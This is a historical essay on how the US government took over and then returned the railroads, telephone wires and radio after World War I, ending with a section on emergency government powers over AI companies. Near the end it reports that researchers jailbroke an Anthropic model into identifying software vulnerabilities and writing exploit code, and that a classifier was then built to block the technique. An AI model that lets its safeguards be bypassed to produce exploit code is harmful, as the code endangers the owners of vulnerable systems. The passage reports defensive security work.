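Railroads that needed capital could borrow from a new federal fund of $300 million, for up to five years at 6 percent interest. The ICC had to find that a company needed the loan to serve the public properly and would probably be able to repay it. Companies could also take up to ten years to repay what they already owed the government for wartime improvements. The interest rate was not much lower than the nearly 7 percent AT&T had complained about paying in 1919, but these terms helped railroads that private lenders might have turned away.

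Congress set aside another $200 million to settle the accounts of federal control. Cummins had to defend the cost of these settlements, according to EBSCO's *On the Transportation Act of 1920*. He estimated that payments for damage to the railroads' property and equipment would exceed $220 million, an amount many critics thought excessive. The companies eventually claimed $768 million for neglected maintenance. His estimate was about 29 percent of that, close to the share they had accepted in the early settlements.

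### The 5.5 percent target

Congress told the ICC to set rates so that the railroads as a whole, or all those in a region, would earn a fair return on the total value of their property "as nearly as may be," assuming honest, efficient and economical management. For the first two years the ICC had to treat 5.5 percent as the fair return, and it could add up to half a percent to pay for improvements. After that it chose the percentage itself, and Time reports that it later settled on 5.75. The law did not guarantee the railroads a return of 5.5 percent, although some accounts say it did.

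Suppose a region had two railroads, each worth $100 million, and one earned $8 million while the other earned $3 million. Together they would earn $11 million on $200 million, or 5.5 percent. The ICC would have hit its target, but the weaker railroad would still earn only 3 percent, and no one would owe it the difference. If both railroads had a bad year, the ICC could raise their future rates, but the Treasury would not make up what they had lost.

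Still, the target largely settled the prewar argument over whether a railroad's financial needs could justify higher rates. Congress now required the ICC to consider what the railroads needed as a group, including money to expand. David Gordon writes in the encyclopedia entry *Esch-Cummings Transportation Act 41 Stat. 456 (1920)* that Congress cared more about strengthening the industry than preventing abuses. That is true of the rate rule, but much of the rest of the law still dealt with abuses.

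Critics complained that the ICC valued the railroads too highly, which would raise the earnings it had to aim for and so the rates that shippers paid. But the industry as a whole earned less than the target return throughout the 1920s, measured against the companies' own figures for what they had invested.

### The recapture clause

The rate rule created a problem wherever strong and weak railroads competed. Two lines between the same cities have to charge about the same, or shippers will use the cheaper one. But a rate high enough to support the weaker line would give the stronger one a very large profit. Congress dealt with this through what became known as the recapture clause, which took part of that profit.

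The clause applied to each railroad separately and only to earnings above 6 percent of the value of its property. For the stronger railroad in the example, worth $100 million and earning $8 million:

Threshold = 6% × $100 million = $6 million

Excess = $8 million − $6 million = $2 million

Paid to the ICC = ½ × $2 million = $1 million

The railroad had to put the other $1 million in a reserve fund, which it could use to pay dividends, interest or rent in any year when it earned less than 6 percent. Once the reserve reached 5 percent of the property's value, or $5 million in this case, the company could spend its half of any further excess as it liked. The ICC could also let a newly built line keep all its earnings for up to ten years, so that the clause would not discourage construction.

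The ICC was to lend its share to railroads or use it to buy equipment to lease to them. Time's *Rail Earnings* describes this as helping "impoverished rivals," but a borrower had to offer adequate security and show that it could repay the loan at 6 percent interest, so the poorest railroads might not have qualified. The statute set the recapture threshold at 6 percent. *Rail Earnings* gives it as 5.75 percent, which was the ICC's target for the industry.

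Railroads challenged the clause as a seizure of their property, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Dayton-Goose Creek Railway Co. v. United States* (1924). The Court accepted that Congress could set rates for the railroads as a group and then claim part of what the strongest lines earned from those rates.

The clause was much harder to apply than to defend, because the amount a company owed depended on what its railroad was worth, and prices had risen sharply since the war began. If the ICC valued a railroad at $100 million using mostly prewar prices, a company earning $8 million owed it $1 million. If the ICC instead accepted the current cost of rebuilding the railroad, say $140 million, the threshold rose to $8.4 million and the company owed nothing.

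This dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case involving the St. Louis & O'Fallon, a short coal line in Illinois. In February 1927 the ICC ordered the railroad to hand over half of its excess income for 1920 to 1923, with interest, and to put the other half in reserve. Justice James McReynolds, who as Attorney General had received the Kingsbury Commitment, wrote the Court's 1929 opinion in *St. Louis & O'Fallon Ry. Co.* The Court set the order aside because the ICC had not properly considered what it would cost to rebuild the line at current prices. It also ruled that a railroad with good grounds for contesting an order owed no interest for the period before the lower court's final decree.

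After nine years, the ICC would have had to reconsider its valuations before it could collect with any confidence. Then the Depression wiped out most of the profits. In 1933, Congress retroactively repealed the recapture clause and returned the money the ICC had collected. Congress also replaced the percentage target with a looser instruction to consider the railroads' need for revenue and the effect of rates on traffic.

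### The ICC's new powers

Other parts of the law lasted much longer. Before the war the ICC could stop a railroad from charging too much, and the law now also let it set a minimum rate or the exact rate. The ICC could use this power to prevent a strong railroad from cutting prices to ruin a weaker competitor, but doing so could also keep shippers from getting lower rates.

In return, Congress cut the maximum time the ICC could suspend a company's new rate while it held hearings, from ten months to 120 days plus another 30. After that the rate took effect, but the ICC could order refunds if it later found an increase unjustified.

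A railroad also needed the ICC's permission to issue stock or bonds, except for a limited amount of short-term notes. It had to show that the issue was for a lawful purpose, was reasonably necessary, and would not harm its ability to serve the public. Securities issued without permission were void, and an officer who knowingly took part could go to prison for up to three years. After 1921 nobody could be a director of two railroads without the ICC's approval. Congress was responding to financial mismanagement that had damaged investors' confidence before the war.

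Under the same principle, a railroad could not build, extend or abandon a line until the ICC certified that doing so suited "public convenience and necessity." The ICC could also order a company to extend a line if the cost would not weaken its other services. These controls could prevent the kind of duplication that had left the country with too much track, but they could also force a company to keep running trains that lost money while it waited for permission to stop.

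Some of the new powers came almost directly from the Railroad Administration's experience. In an emergency such as a shortage of cars or a traffic jam, the ICC could now:

- move cars and locomotives without regard to which company owned them
- make railroads share terminals and nearby main-line track
- send traffic over another company's line
- give some freight priority, or require permits for it

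The ICC could do this at once, without a hearing, and work out the payments between the companies later. In wartime the President could tell it which traffic was essential for national defense. Companies could also pool traffic or earnings in ordinary times if they all agreed and the ICC found that pooling would improve service or save money without unduly restricting competition.

The War Board had lacked nearly all of these powers in 1917. With them, a similar crisis would have been much easier to manage without taking over the railroads. But Congress did not make wartime methods permanent. Shippers regained their right to choose a route, and a railroad that ignored their instructions could be liable to another railroad that lost business as a result.

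Few of the planned mergers happened. Congress told the ICC to draw up a plan for merging the railroads into a limited number of systems that would still compete with one another and earn about the same return. The ICC published a tentative plan in 1921, based on work by the economist William Ripley, and a final one in 1929. But a merger needed the consent of every company involved, and prosperous railroads had little reason to take on weak ones. Congress dropped the plan in 1940. Railroads kept buying control of one another, which the law allowed with the ICC's approval, but they mostly chose partners that suited their own interests.

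The states also lost some control over rates, since the ICC could now override state rates that discriminated against interstate commerce. Wisconsin tested this by holding passenger fares to 2 cents a mile when the interstate fare had risen to 3.6 cents. In 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the ICC. Local passengers used the same tracks and trains as interstate ones, so if they paid less than their share, interstate passengers and shippers would have to pay more for the railroads to earn a fair return. In 1919 the Court had upheld federal control of local rates as a war power, but the 1922 ruling upheld much of the same authority as ordinary regulation of commerce.

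Most of the ICC's powers over railroads survived for decades. Congress cut them back heavily in 1980 and abolished the commission at the end of 1995, but railroads still need a successor agency's approval to merge or abandon lines.

### The Railroad Labor Board

The President appointed the Railroad Labor Board's nine members with the Senate's consent. Three represented the workers, three the companies and three the public. Any decision needed five votes, and a wage decision needed at least one of them to come from a public member. Requiring a public member's vote addressed the weakness that Dixon had seen in wartime boards with no neutral members, which could have agreed on higher wages and passed the cost on. The board could also suspend a raise that a company and its workers had agreed on, if it was likely to require a substantial increase in rates.

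Congress told the board to set "just and reasonable" wages, taking account of the cost of living, pay in other industries, and the danger, skill and responsibility of the work. But if a company or union defied a decision, the board could only hold a hearing and announce the violation. The conference committee had dropped Cummins's ban on strikes without adding another way to enforce decisions.

The board raised wages in 1920, but a depression followed and the companies asked to cut them. In 1921 the board approved large pay cuts across the industry and ended the national agreements that the Railroad Administration had signed. Some companies disobeyed the board. The Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, refused to follow its instructions on how employees should choose their representatives, and in 1923 the Supreme Court confirmed that the board could enforce its decisions only through publicity.

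In 1922 the board approved another wage cut for repair and maintenance workers. The cut for shopmen was 7 cents an hour, or about 12 percent. Many workers were already angry that railroads were sending repair work to nonunion contractors. About 400,000 workers, most of them shopmen, went on strike on 1 July. Two days later the board's chairman, Ben Hooper, pushed through a resolution that declared the strikers had given up their rights before the board and encouraged the railroads to hire permanent replacements. The resolution made the board useless as a mediator, and its attempt to bring the two sides together in mid-July failed.

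President Warren Harding proposed a settlement on 28 July, but the companies rejected it. On 1 September Attorney General Harry Daugherty obtained a sweeping injunction against the strike. The strike gradually collapsed as shopmen made separate deals with individual railroads. Within three years of the railroads' return, the unions had lost much of what they had gained under McAdoo and Hines.

The strike also ruined the board politically, although the board survived for almost four more years. The larger railroads and the unions negotiated a replacement, which Congress enacted as the Railway Labor Act in May 1926. The new law abolished the Labor Board and relied on bargaining, mediation and voluntary arbitration. It had a better chance of working because both sides had helped write it. It still governs railroad labor relations in amended form.

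### Telephone prices and mergers

The wires went back to their owners without a comparable set of new federal rules, but some of Burleson's policies survived. AT&T kept the connection charge for new subscribers, even though he had introduced it as a wartime measure. It also kept the single national schedule for long-distance prices.

Janson and Yoo trace a larger change, the spread of rate averaging, to that schedule. Under rate averaging, a company charges the same price for the same service everywhere, even though some places cost more to serve. State commissions began applying it to local service after the war, and by the 1920s statewide averaging was a standard part of telephone regulation. They argue that this made city customers subsidize rural ones, as the Post Office's letter rates already did.

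The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Burleson did spread uniform pricing, although the states might have adopted it anyway. But larger telephone systems cost more per subscriber at the time, so in local service rural customers may at first have subsidized city ones. Automatic switching later made it cheaper to serve large cities. The other well-known telephone subsidy, in which long-distance callers helped pay for local service, began only in the 1950s.

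Burleson also got his merger law, though only after he left office. The Willis-Graham Act, which Harding signed on 10 June 1921, exempted mergers between competing telephone companies from the antitrust laws if the ICC approved them. This freed AT&T from what remained of the Kingsbury Commitment.

AT&T's independent competitors also had reasons to want the act. They had been looking for a way to sell or merge since at least 1915, when they appointed a committee to study joining the Bell System. They had finished wiring the towns that Bell ignored, and further growth meant competing with Bell directly, which was expensive. They told Congress that some of them might go bankrupt if they could not sell or combine. Many customers also disliked paying for two telephones. The ICC later approved nearly all of Bell's purchases.

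Bell's purchases suggest that the legal rules mattered. The number of telephone lines it bought fell for several years after the Kingsbury Commitment, rose in 1917 when the Justice Department loosened the terms, and peaked in 1918 under Burleson. He cannot have started the rise, because it began before federal control. Purchases fell again in 1919 and 1920, then rose after the Willis-Graham Act passed.

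### Who controlled local telephone rates

The states recovered more power over telephones than over railroads. The Transportation Act left interstate calls and telegrams under the ICC but excluded messages within one state. The act's 5.5 percent target applied only to railroads, so the ICC could not use it to override local telephone rates as it had overridden Wisconsin's train fares.

In *Smith v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1930), the Supreme Court required regulators to divide the cost of telephone equipment between interstate and local service, even though the same lines and switchboards handled both. The states would regulate rates for local service. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission and denied it authority over charges and services within a state.

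Janson and Yoo think Burleson's poor record and his disregard for state regulators probably made judges and legislators less willing to give the federal government control of local telephones. They note that the Court had treated railroads very differently, holding in the Wisconsin case that "commerce is a unit and does not regard state lines." Burleson certainly angered the state commissions, but a simpler reason for the difference is that only about half of one percent of telephone calls crossed a state line. Low local telephone rates therefore had little effect on interstate calls, whereas low local train fares could seriously weaken a national railroad system. The states would have had a good case even without Burleson's record, though his record may have strengthened it.

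### How much government operation remained

The government stopped running the railroads and the wires almost completely. The main exception was a fleet of boats and barges it had acquired during the war for use on rivers and canals. The Transportation Act transferred them to the Secretary of War and required him to keep the services going, and the government operated barges until 1953.

Federal regulation grew far more for railroads than for telephones. In 1916 a railroad could issue bonds, build a branch line or close one without asking the ICC, but after 1920 it needed permission for all three. Some of this would probably have happened without the war, since the Republicans had already proposed exclusive federal regulation in 1916. By 1921 AT&T needed the ICC's approval to buy a competitor, but before the war it had promised the Justice Department not to buy one at all, so in that respect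 federal regulation of telephones was looser in 1921 than in 1914.

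## Why federal control was reversed

Historians have attributed the end of federal control to its legal deadlines, higher prices, poor service, lost political support, the 1918 election and the cost of public ownership. The railroads and the wires are useful to compare because railroad workers campaigned for continued federal control, while federal control of the wires lost nearly all its supporters. In a third case, the Navy ran radio for longer than the government ran the railroads or the wires, and also bought part of the industry.

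### What historians have argued

Janson and Yoo give several reasons why the government returned the wires to private owners. Supporters had promised that the takeover would be temporary, and the armistice removed the emergency that justified it. Rate increases angered subscribers, and Burleson alienated the unions and the state commissions. Many legislators and members of the public thought the Post Office had run the network badly, and critics accused the government of widespread censorship.

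Janson and Yoo also argue that a private company can sell stock to people who are willing to risk a loss, while a government has to build telephone lines with taxes, revenue or borrowed money. A government may also avoid risks that would benefit the public. European governments that owned both telegraphs and telephones protected their telegraph revenue from telephone competition. They conclude that government operation works best when technology is stable, the risks are clear and the industry needs little new investment.

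Two historians whom Janson and Yoo quote emphasize the effect on public opinion. Richard John, in *Network Nation* (2010), argues that the failure of postalization made corporate ownership of the wires seem legitimate. Christopher May, in *In the Name of War* (1989), thinks its most lasting effect "was to discredit the principle of state socialism." These arguments explain why proposals for a government telephone got so little support in the 1920s better than they explain why Congress gave up the wires in 1919.

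The same problem affects John and Laborie's argument that Bell's work for the Army in France helped discredit government ownership. Bell executives had expected war work to improve the company's reputation, and the Army's operators were fast, connecting calls in about 12 seconds, compared with 40 to 60 seconds on the prewar French network. But *Circuits of Victory*, a history celebrating Bell's work, was published with the company's support in 1921, two years after the telephone lines returned to their private owners.

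K. Austin Kerr's *American Railroad Politics* (1968) focuses on the conflict among shippers, companies and workers over rates and wages. Sciabarra's *Government and the Railroads During World War I* (2003), a libertarian essay that draws on Kerr, calls the Railroad Administration an unofficial agency of "revenge" against the shippers. Shippers had used the ICC and state governments to restrain the railroads, and in 1913 alone 42 state legislatures passed 230 railroad laws.

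The idea of revenge fits 1918, when McAdoo raised rates without public hearings, but not 1919, when Hines kept freight so cheap that taxpayers were subsidizing it. Still, shippers had good reason to want the ICC back, because they could challenge rates there. Janson and Yoo report that shippers who preferred the ICC led the opposition to Cummins's bill in the House.

Janson and Yoo also say the railroads were in no hurry to reclaim their lines, because the government had been more generous with rates than the ICC. This is not a very good explanation, since the owners received the same rent whatever the rates were. They mainly worried about having to operate under the old rules again.

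### The Navy takes over radio

In 1917 radio was used mainly to send telegraph messages to ships and across oceans. The leading company in the United States was American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British firm. It had a monopoly on American wireless service by 1912, according to Douglas's *Inventing American Broadcasting* (1987).

Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, already wanted government control of radio before the United States entered the war. In December 1916 Representative Joshua Alexander, a Missouri Democrat, introduced a bill that would have let government stations carry commercial messages. Daniels asked Congress to go further and buy every commercial station within two years. He argued that private stations interfered with other traffic, and that the government should have control before any threat of war.

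Howeth (1963) describes the companies' objections to the bill in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, part of a history of Navy communications. Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, complained that the government could set his company's rates and then undercut them, because the limits would not apply to government stations. Most amateur groups also opposed the bill, although the American Radio Relay League supported it. Hearings began in January 1917, but the United States broke off relations with Germany before the committee finished its work.

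Once war began, Daniels no longer needed the bill. A 1912 law, which the Naval Submarine League quotes, let the President close radio stations in wartime or have a government department use them, with just compensation to the owners. Wilson invoked it on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war. The Navy took over 59 commercial stations, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. It closed the others and made amateurs lower their antennas and disconnect their equipment.

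The Navy also helped manufacturers get around a patent problem. Different companies and inventors owned parts of the same technology, so anyone who built a modern radio risked a lawsuit. American Marconi held a patent essential to the vacuum tube, which could detect, amplify and generate radio signals. AT&T held other tube patents and, as Douglas reports, had paid the inventor Lee de Forest $90,000 for a license to use his tube in radio. The government took responsibility for any infringement in equipment it ordered, so manufacturers could use the best designs.

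Unlike the Railroad Administration and the Post Office, the Navy then bought much of the industry it was running. It bought the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, a California firm, and American Marconi's smaller coastal stations. The New York Herald (1918) reported that by December 1918 the Navy owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations. American Marconi still owned its high-power transoceanic stations. Officials justified the purchases as a wartime necessity, but Howeth says they also wanted to remove British influence and, if possible, establish a government monopoly.

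### Congress rejects a permanent Navy monopoly

Ten days after the armistice, Alexander introduced a bill to make Navy control of radio permanent, which Daniels and Wilson supported. The Navy said it needed a near monopoly to carry out international agreements and to keep private stations from interfering with messages to the fleet, according to the newspaper report *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*.

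Radio companies, equipment manufacturers and the Radio Club of America testified against the bill, as *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill* reported on 19 December. A student of electrophysics supported the bill, arguing that government ownership would encourage invention and treat inventors more fairly.

The Navy's purchases had already angered members of Congress. Representative George Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused Daniels of spending public money on commercial radio systems after the committee had refused to approve a purchase bill. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to set the new bill aside. Congress then banned further purchases, and one congressman said the House should impeach Daniels. Janson and Yoo add that the Navy had offended both the companies and the amateurs, and had wasted its energy fighting the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department over control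 of radio.

Most Navy officials then gave up on government ownership and began to support a strong private company under American control. Daniels still favored government ownership, and in July 1919 he asked Congress to give the Navy a monopoly of overseas and ship-to-shore radio. Congress did not act on the proposal.

### The Radio Corporation of America

While Congress was considering the bill, British Marconi was trying to buy 24 Alexanderson alternators from General Electric for just over $3 million. These transmitters could send reliable signals across an ocean. The British already dominated undersea cables, and Commander Stanford Hooper, a Navy radio officer, feared that the sale would let them dominate international radio too.

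Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard met General Electric's executives on 7 and 8 April 1919 and persuaded them not to sell. Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963) recounts that Bullard told Owen Young, a General Electric director, that Wilson wanted an American company to control the technology. Nobody examined Wilson's part until 1929, when both he and Bullard were dead, so it is hard to know exactly what Wilson ordered.

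General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing the alternator and now had no buyer. It worked with the Navy on a plan for a new company to use the machines, and by the end of May the two had drafted an agreement under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the company a monopoly. Daniels still preferred government ownership and hesitated to approve a private monopoly, so General Electric went ahead without the agreement.

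General Electric then negotiated with American Marconi and bought 364,826 of its shares from the British parent company. The British directors were reluctant to sell but feared that Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations. General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919, and RCA took over American Marconi's business the following month. Only US citizens could serve as RCA directors or officers, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. Bullard attended board meetings as the government's representative.

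Hanna, in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917-2009*, writes that the Navy refused to return the industry to its previous owners and gave it to RCA instead. This is a little misleading, because General Electric paid the British for their shares, and American Marconi's other stockholders were offered RCA stock for theirs. Nally became RCA's president, and the employees kept their jobs. But the Navy's pressure did force the British parent out of a company it had controlled before the war.

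Navy control ended on 1 March 1920, the same day as federal control of the railroads, and RCA immediately began sending messages across the Atlantic. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought. In June Congress allowed it to carry private messages for two years in places without adequate commercial service. Congress later extended this permission and made it permanent in 1927.

### What the three takeovers had in common

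The three industries returned to private control at different speeds and under different arrangements:

| | Railroads | Wires | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of federal control | 26 months | 12 months | 35 months |
| Time from armistice to return | Nearly 16 months | Under 9 months | Nearly 16 months |
| Main supporters of keeping control | Unions and McAdoo | Burleson | Daniels |
| Who had the business afterwards | Former owners | Former owners | RCA, with the Navy keeping many coastal stations |

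Poor service helps explain why the wires went back quickly, but government control could end without it. The Navy made radio more reliable. Howeth's *United States Navy's Contributions to Radio and Communications Industries* (1963) reports that the Navy could count on radio communication across the Atlantic by the end of the war. This Navy history may be too generous, but American Marconi's opposition did not depend on how well the Navy performed. The company opposed the 1918 bill with the same arguments against government competition and ownership that it had used in January 1917, before the Navy had run any of its stations.

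High prices cannot explain all three returns either. Burleson's rate increases made government telephone service much less appealing, but Congress returned the railroads knowing that private owners would need to charge even more than the government did.

The loss of supporters mattered more for the telephone lines than for the railroads. By June 1919 the telephone companies, the state commissions and at least some of the workers wanted Burleson gone, so Congress had little reason to delay returning the lines. The railroad unions still supported federal control but could not save it. Their support may have prolonged the debate, but the railroads took longer to return mainly because Congress wanted to write new rules for them first.

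In January 1919, two House committees with Democratic chairmen turned against permanent federal control of radio and the telephones. The Republicans had won the November election but did not take over Congress until March, so their victory does not fully explain the reversal. Howeth thinks the election helped the opponents of Navy control, and committee members certainly knew the results when they voted. But the vote on radio was unanimous, so Alexander could not count on his own party either. The plans had already lost support in committee before the new Congress made them much harder to revive.

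Fear of socialism probably played a similar role. A general strike in Seattle in February 1919 alarmed many Americans, and opponents of the Plumb Plan compared it to the Soviet system. But Wilson promised in May to return the railroads, and the Justice Department did not begin its mass arrests of suspected radicals until November. This fear made the unions' campaign harder, but the House committees had turned against permanent control of radio and the telephones before the Seattle strike.

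Cost was a serious obstacle to buying the railroads. At $16 billion, they would have increased the federal debt, already more than $25 billion in 1919, by over half. The Bell System would have been far cheaper. Its depreciation allowance was 5.72 percent of the book value of its plant, so the $60.2 million allowance for the year of federal control implies a value of:

$60.2 million ÷ 0.0572 = about $1.05 billion

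This figure leaves out land and the independent companies, but it is still only a small fraction of the cost of the railroads. Congress dropped the telephone purchase within weeks, so cost was probably not the deciding factor.

The difficulty of financing growth and new technology doesn't distinguish the cases very well either. Telephone and radio technology was changing quickly and railroad technology was more settled, but the government gave up all three. European governments financed growing telephone systems, although Janson and Yoo note that American service developed faster. The need for capital was a good argument against government ownership and made temporary control harder to manage, but there is less evidence that it determined how Congress voted.

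### Deadlines and ownership

The railroads and the wires both returned to their private owners before the United States had ratified a peace treaty, so the legal deadlines did not directly end federal control. A 1912 law let the government use radio stations in wartime but set no separate deadline.

The deadlines mattered because McAdoo, Burleson and the unions needed Congress to pass a new law to extend federal control, and their opponents only had to block it. If control had been open-ended, opponents would have needed a law to end it, which a president who disagreed could have vetoed. But Wilson was willing to return the railroads and the wires, so they might have gone back to their owners in 1919 or 1920 even without deadlines.

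The owners' legal title also favored return. The government was only renting the railroads and telephone lines, so permanent ownership would have required Congress to authorize a purchase. The best comparison is the Navy's coastal radio stations, which the Navy had bought and which it kept after giving up control of the rest of the radio industry. The Navy also needed stations to communicate with its ships, so legal title was probably not the only reason it kept them.

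Legal claims affected who received a business more than whether it returned to private hands. Hanna describes how the government seized the American subsidiaries of German companies, including the drug firm Merck, as enemy property. It did not plan to return them to their German parent companies, but it did not run them permanently either. In 1919 it auctioned Merck to a group led by the firm's former owners, who had to cut their ties with the German company. British Marconi also lost control of its American business, which a private company took over.

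The main reason in both cases was that Congress was never willing to buy the industries outright. A majority for public ownership could have extended the deadlines and paid the owners. Because there was no such majority, federal control was likely to end even where the government had done a good job. The temporary terms also look nearly necessary for the reversal, because they let federal control end without a divided Congress having to agree on a sale. Higher prices, labor disputes, Burleson's unpopularity and the Republican victory mostly made the return faster and more certain.

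This conclusion is tentative. All three industries went back to private operation, so there is no permanent American takeover from the period to compare them with. A president who fought harder for public ownership might also have changed some votes. Wilson backed the radio bill but never endorsed a plan to buy the railroads.

### Railroads in World War II and afterwards

When the United States entered World War II in December 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt left the railroads under private management. He created the Office of Defense Transportation to coordinate them and chose Joseph Eastman, a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission, to run it. The government also left the national telephone network in private hands.

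Roosevelt knew the earlier experience well. He had been Assistant Secretary of the Navy during the radio takeover and had dealt with General Electric over the alternators. He also ran for vice president in 1920 on the Democratic ticket, which won only 34 percent of the vote. A Daily Herald column contrasts his approach with Wilson's "wartime socialism." Political caution may have influenced him, but he also had less need to take over the railroads, because the ICC now had emergency powers over them and the ports were not jammed as they had been in 1917.

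The government did seize railroads during labor disputes. In March 1942 it took over the Toledo, Peoria & Western, a small Midwestern line whose president refused to accept arbitration, and kept it until October 1945. Roosevelt seized the nation's major railroads on 27 December 1943 to prevent a strike and returned them on 18 January 1944.

President Harry Truman used the same method after the fighting ended. He seized the railroads on 17 May 1946, but engineers and trainmen went on strike on the 23rd. The strike ended two days later, and the government returned the lines on the 26th. The government controlled the railroads again from May to July 1948 and from August 1950 to May 1952, both times under Truman.

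The last of these seizures lasted almost twenty-one months, not much shorter than federal control in World War I, but its purpose was to keep the trains running during a dispute over pay and working rules. The government left company managers in charge of operations. Unlike McAdoo, it did not try to combine the railroads into a single system.

### The ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier level, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. If Higgs is right, World War I should have left the government with more power over the railroads and telephone lines than it had before the war, even after it returned them to their owners.

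The theory fits the evidence poorly if power means running the business, because the government gave up almost all of the railroads and the telephone and telegraph lines. The Navy's coastal radio stations were a small exception. Janson and Yoo see the return of the telephones as reassuring evidence that emergency measures need not last.

Railroad regulation fits the theory much better. The Transportation Act of 1920 expanded the ICC's powers more than Janson and Yoo suggest when they write that it largely restored the prewar system. Some of that expansion might have happened without the war, though the new emergency powers owed a lot to wartime experience.

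Wartime control led to less lasting federal power over telephones than over railroads, because the states regained control of local telephone rates. Janson and Yoo suggest that a wartime precedent can limit government power later. Once the Supreme Court had approved federal control of local telephone rates as a war measure, it may have felt less able to approve it in peacetime. That is possible, but a similar wartime ruling on railroads did not stop the Court from letting the ICC override state rates in 1922.

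Radio regulation also grew after the war, mostly because broadcasters crowded the band. Broadcasting became popular in late 1921, and Howeth says its rapid growth created the need for stronger federal regulation. Wartime Navy control helped develop the equipment but does not explain this later need.

The power to seize railroads outlasted all of the wartime agencies. Congress had granted it in a 1916 clause meant for moving troops and military supplies, before the United States entered the war, and Wilson's takeover showed how much a president could do with it. Truman used the clause to stop railroad strikes in 1948 and 1950, after the fighting in World War II was over but before the United States had formally ended the war with Germany and Japan.

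## What the episode suggests for emergency control of AI

The power that Wilson used to take over the railroads was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026. *Control of transportation systems in time of war* keeps the 1916 clause in much the same words, with the Secretary of Defense in place of the Secretary of War. A president could use it to control the railroads that deliver equipment to a data center, but probably not to take over a company that trains AI models there.

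The wartime power over the wires is now in section 606 of the Communications Act. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) says that the President can order phone companies to give defense messages priority, suspend federal communications rules, and close communication facilities or take control of them. The section originally let him take only radio stations, and Congress extended it to wires in 1942. *Powers of President*, a U.S. Congress committee report on that change, describes the power as one for use "in time of war or threatened war." Control of the wires must end within six months after the war or threat ends.

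Owners have much the same protection as in 1918. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §606*, an owner who rejects the President's offer of compensation gets 75 percent of it at once and can sue for more. During World War I, a railroad could draw up to 90 percent while it disputed its rent.

Section 606 could cover the networks that connect users to an AI model, so a president might be able to cut off access in wartime. Applying it to the model itself would strain the text, because the section deals with communication, and training and running a model are computation.

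### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law that fits AI companies best. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that its best-established power lets the government require a company to fill government orders before any others. The President can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. These broader powers are largely untested, and the government has barely used the power to allocate since the Korean War.

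The original act also allowed the President to requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense reports. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take possession of an AI company, as Wilson did with the railroads, would therefore probably need a new law.

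Even the remaining powers are temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for all but a few of the act's provisions. A House bill would extend the act for five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). On 22 October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the act was still going to energy projects, including a gas pipeline, though spending money under the act is different from using it to compel a company.

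### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use the act against Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

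Rozenshtein argues that the legal answer depends on what the government demanded. If it wanted only Claude without the contract's restrictions, it could say it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, though the act's broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government.

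The government would have a weaker case if it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself, because that looks much more like ordering a new product. The act does not clearly authorize such an order, and the regulations generally let a company refuse to supply something it does not already make, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining might also violate the company's right to free speech, if courts treat training decisions as expression.

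By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat. The legal publication Lawfare reports that the administration instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products across the government, and argues that the designation went beyond what the law allows. Rozenshtein had already noticed that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Anthropic a supply chain risk while claiming to need its technology badly enough to compel access.

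In 1917 Wilson wanted to run competing railroads as one system, which no single company could do for him. Hegseth, by contrast, wanted better terms from one supplier and did not need to run the company to get them.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The government went further on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Export controls limit who may receive sensitive technology and can cover foreigners inside the United States as well as buyers abroad. Michael Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, quotes the order as covering "any foreign national," including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

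Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. The two models were the same underneath, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

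Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, but the evidence was relevant because if anyone could get the same help from another model, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect the public from that technique.

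The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research.

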